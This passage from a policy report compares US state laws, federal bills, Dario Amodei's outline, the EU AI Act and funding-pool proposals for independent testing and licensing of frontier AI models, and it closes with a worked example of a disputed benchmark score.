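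The auditor checks, among other things, whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test any model. Developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, but may make them read it on the premises and forbid them to take notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still apply the redactions. A state official who suspects that a company has used a trade secret claim to hide something embarrassing may therefore have only the company's description of what it removed.

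Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A bad audit does not by itself stop a release, but it may expose the developer to a penalty, because the Act requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This makes a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

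Illinois also comes closest to licensing developers. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement gives details such as the company's names, addresses and main owners, so the requirement is more like company registration than a banking licence.

#### The federal bills

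Under both federal proposals, the government would license evaluators, and the largest developers would have to undergo assessments. California and Illinois have each enacted one of these measures. The Great American draft would override some state laws on AI. The Illinois Act already lets a developer follow a federal law in its place if the state agency finds that the federal law requires equivalent incident reports and audits.

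Kalkar and colleagues do not describe either proposal in their comparison as a system of release permits. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would verify every six months that a developer was reducing catastrophic risks. At the current rate of about one new model every two months, a leading company could release two or three models between assessments.

### A government test with a deadline

Requiring a test before release doesn't necessarily give the tester control over the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Testing before release would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet its deadlines.

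Suppose five companies each release six models a year, CAISI has enough people to examine ten, and companies may release a model once the testing deadline passes. The other 20 models would go out untested, even if every official worked hard and every company obeyed the law, and the companies would have little reason to help CAISI finish on time. If no model could go out until CAISI had finished testing it, those 20 would wait in a queue, and the companies would probably lobby for CAISI to get a larger budget.

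The institute also questioned whether such a system needs private evaluators. It argued that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, setting up a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private evaluators. This is a good argument for a few very dangerous capabilities, especially where the tests involve secrets. It is weaker for hospital software or hiring tools, where thousands of companies would need assessments. It also depends on the government being able to recruit the experts.

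### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's position on compulsory testing has become firmer as its models have improved. In March 2024 the company expected some legal requirement for third-party testing but thought it was not obvious what the requirement should be. In a June 2026 essay, quoted by the Assembly committee, Dario Amodei argued that AI regulation should be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency would have the power to block or withdraw a model.

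On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five elements for a federal law, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
- Government bodies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
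- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The last element separates Amodei's outline from the laws and bills in the table. An evaluator would report what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and a public authority would decide whether that was good enough. The company could not release a model the government had blocked, though it could still delay one the government had allowed.

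A power to block releases is weaker than the approval requirement in aviation, which Amodei took as his model. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new type until the regulator approves it, so an overworked regulator delays the manufacturer. If an AI company may release a model unless the government objects, the company can do so before an overworked regulator has finished reviewing it. A bill would have to specify which rule applies.

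The waiting period could slow development a great deal. If a company builds a new model every 60 days, each with the help of the one before, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 150 days and cut the number of generations from about six to 2.4 a year. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

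Unlike the Great American draft, Amodei's outline would have federal law set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also leave companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

The public outline is stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic had offered to members of Congress in October. Under the draft, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, on a scale of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator can rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent before a model's release, when nobody outside the company has used it. A limit on capabilities that outgrow their safeguards would let the government act much earlier. Two laws could therefore block very different numbers of models even if they used the same tests and licensed evaluators.

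### Too much or too little

President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying strict ones could slow American progress and help China catch up, according to InfoCom. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best released model was about eight months behind the frontier. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a 90-day wait could use up more than a third of a lead of that size. Amodei proposes to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. His plan for slowing down therefore relies partly on controls that Congress has yet to pass and officials would have to enforce.

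A second worry is that the costs would protect companies that can afford them, including Anthropic, from competition. If testing and embedded evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 4 percent for one that earns $500 million. The burden on a newcomer is real, but anyone who trains a frontier model already spends far more than $20 million. The cost would become a serious barrier if legislators applied the same rules to small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

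An administration could also abuse the power to block releases, by declaring a company's models dangerous because it disliked the company, or by approving a friendly company's models too easily. Publishing the evaluator's report before the official decision, as the FDA did with its advisers' vote on aducanumab, would make this abuse harder to hide. If the tests were secret, like the NSA's hacking benchmarks, the public would have little to compare the decision with.

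Other critics think the outline does far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and AI safety experts argued that Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

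The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts that it would bind a reluctant company. He points out that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that only required tests would change little. He also asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it was good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, and he takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

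Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether any test could show that a superintelligent system is safe. A licence makes sense only if some models deserve to pass, so a better procedure for applying tests is no use to people who think no existing test could justify passing such a system. Mowshowitz's complaint is easier to address, because legislators could specify what happens when a model fails.

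### The European arrangement

The European Commission can both investigate a general-purpose model and act on what it finds. Under the AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents leave it in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete EU-wide risk.

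If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $6 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $180 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how it will use that power.

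Developers hire outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps companies show that they comply with the Act. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the Code specifies when a company needs independent assessments. Companies that sign agree to have qualified outsiders test their most powerful models, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside testing if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days.

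There are so few evaluators that the second exception could apply quite often. A company that uses it still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, though its decision must take the extra uncertainty into account. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they obey the law.

Europe has a public authority that can overrule a developer, while the enacted American laws on verification do not create one. But a developer is allowed to put a model on the market first and argue with the Commission afterwards, and in practice nobody can recall a model once it has been released for public download.

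### Paying evaluators from a common pool

In California and Illinois, companies may still choose their evaluators and pay them directly. Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier companies instead pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. Kalkar and colleagues have since worked out a similar system in much more detail, with compulsory fees.

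Suppose four developers spend $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion a year. A fee of 0.05 percent of that spending would come to $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, for a fund of $100 million. Legislators would have to make the fees compulsory and payable in advance, so that no company could withhold its share after a bad report.

The money would go to an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators help to govern. Kalkar and colleagues would house it within the body that approves IVOs but give it separate management. A public authority would approve its budget, and it would divide the money among five accounts. The shares below are invented:

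| Account | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | $65 million |
| Reserve for repeat tests and incidents | $15 million |
| Better methods, training and new evaluators | $8 million |
| Public reports | $2 million |
| Administration and oversight | $10 million |

At $2.5 million each, the first account would pay for 26 evaluations and the reserve for six repeats.

When a model needed testing, approved evaluators would compete by submitting their plans. A committee would first reject plans that lacked the necessary expertise or security, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not for a reputation for strictness. The evaluator would receive payment in stages as it finished parts of the work, with no bonus for a favourable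 result or for finding more faults.

The reserve matters most in a dispute. If the company in the virus example rejected the evaluator's treatment of the 12 faulty questions, the administrator could pay a second evaluator to mark all 200 again. Neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto this.

#### The accounting precedent

Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for the compulsory fee. Congress created this nonprofit regulator in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and stockbrokers pay for it through a fee set by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

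The PCAOB is a good precedent for paying the people who check evaluators but a poor one for paying evaluators themselves, because its fees don't fund audits. A committee of a listed company's board still picks the accounting firm, and the company pays the firm directly. The proposed fund is much closer to the environmental audit scheme in Gujarat, where a central pool paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen.

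The board's inspections are also worth copying. Inspectors go back over selected audits to see whether the accountants had enough evidence for their conclusions. They found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures overstate how bad the average audit is, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. They still show that a mature profession with agreed standards makes many mistakes that nobody would have seen without inspections. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves IVOs to review the IVOs' work in the same way, choosing some cases at random and others because the stakes are high or someone has complained.

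Inspecting the evaluators creates its own conflicts of interest. KPMG hired former staff of the PCAOB, the US body that inspects audit firms, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise the files beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. AI evaluation is a small field, so inspectors and evaluators would probably know each other well.

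#### What a pool leaves unsolved

A voluntary fund would still depend on the goodwill of a few companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for the board, but the trust needs further payments from Meta to keep going. The hypothetical fund would lose 40 percent of its money if the largest developer left.

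The sums are also small next to what companies can spend on evaluators they choose themselves. The $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture is twice the whole hypothetical fund. Unless the law gave greater weight to the fund's evaluations, the better-paid work for companies might attract the best people. A fund also can't make companies give evaluators access, so an evaluator with secure pay might still have only four days to test a model.

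### One disputed model under four sets of rules

Suppose the company in the virus example earns $6 billion a year, has spent $12 billion on AI development in the past three years and has trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so that all the rules would cover it. In its published framework, the company promises extra safeguards once a model scores 50 percent. It counts the 12 faulty questions as wrong answers, gets 48 percent and plans to release the model without the safeguards. An outside evaluator would remove those questions and get 51 percent.

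| Question | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company bring in an outsider? | No | Yes, to audit its compliance | Yes, to assess how it reduces risks | Yes, to test the model, unless a government body does so |
| Who approves the outsider? | The state, if the company chooses an IVO | Nobody | The Commerce Department | The government |
| Who rules on the 12 questions? | The company | The company; the auditor may criticise it | The company for its own decision, the evaluator for its report | The tester, and then the government |
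| Who decides on the release? | The company | The company | The company | The company, unless the government blocks it |

In California, the company would probably not hire an IVO, because it can release the model without an audit and a finding of 51 percent would help anyone who later sued over the model. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, but if the framework doesn't explain how to treat faulty questions, the company can argue that 48 percent complies.

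An auditor in Illinois would face the same gap in the framework, and could report that the company had technically kept its promise and recommend a clearer rule. By then the model might have been on sale for most of a year. If the framework did require the company to remove faulty questions, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million, about what the company earns in an hour and a half, for a first violation.

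The FRONTIER Act would introduce a licensed evaluator, whose opinion would be harder to dismiss. Kalkar and colleagues note that CAISI would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards under the bill. If one of these required testers to remove faulty questions for every model, that rule would settle the argument against the company in advance. The assessment might still come months after the release.

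Under Amodei's outline, the dispute could decide whether the company may sell the model. If the law set the limit at 50 percent, a great deal of money would depend on 12 questions about laboratory technique, and the company's lawyers would examine every one. Officials would need their own biologists to defend the score of 51, and they would also have to judge whether the existing safeguards were adequate. If Congress instead adopted the wording of Anthropic's October draft, the government could not act on either score, because a model that answers half of a set of laboratory questions does not by itself pose an imminent catastrophic risk.
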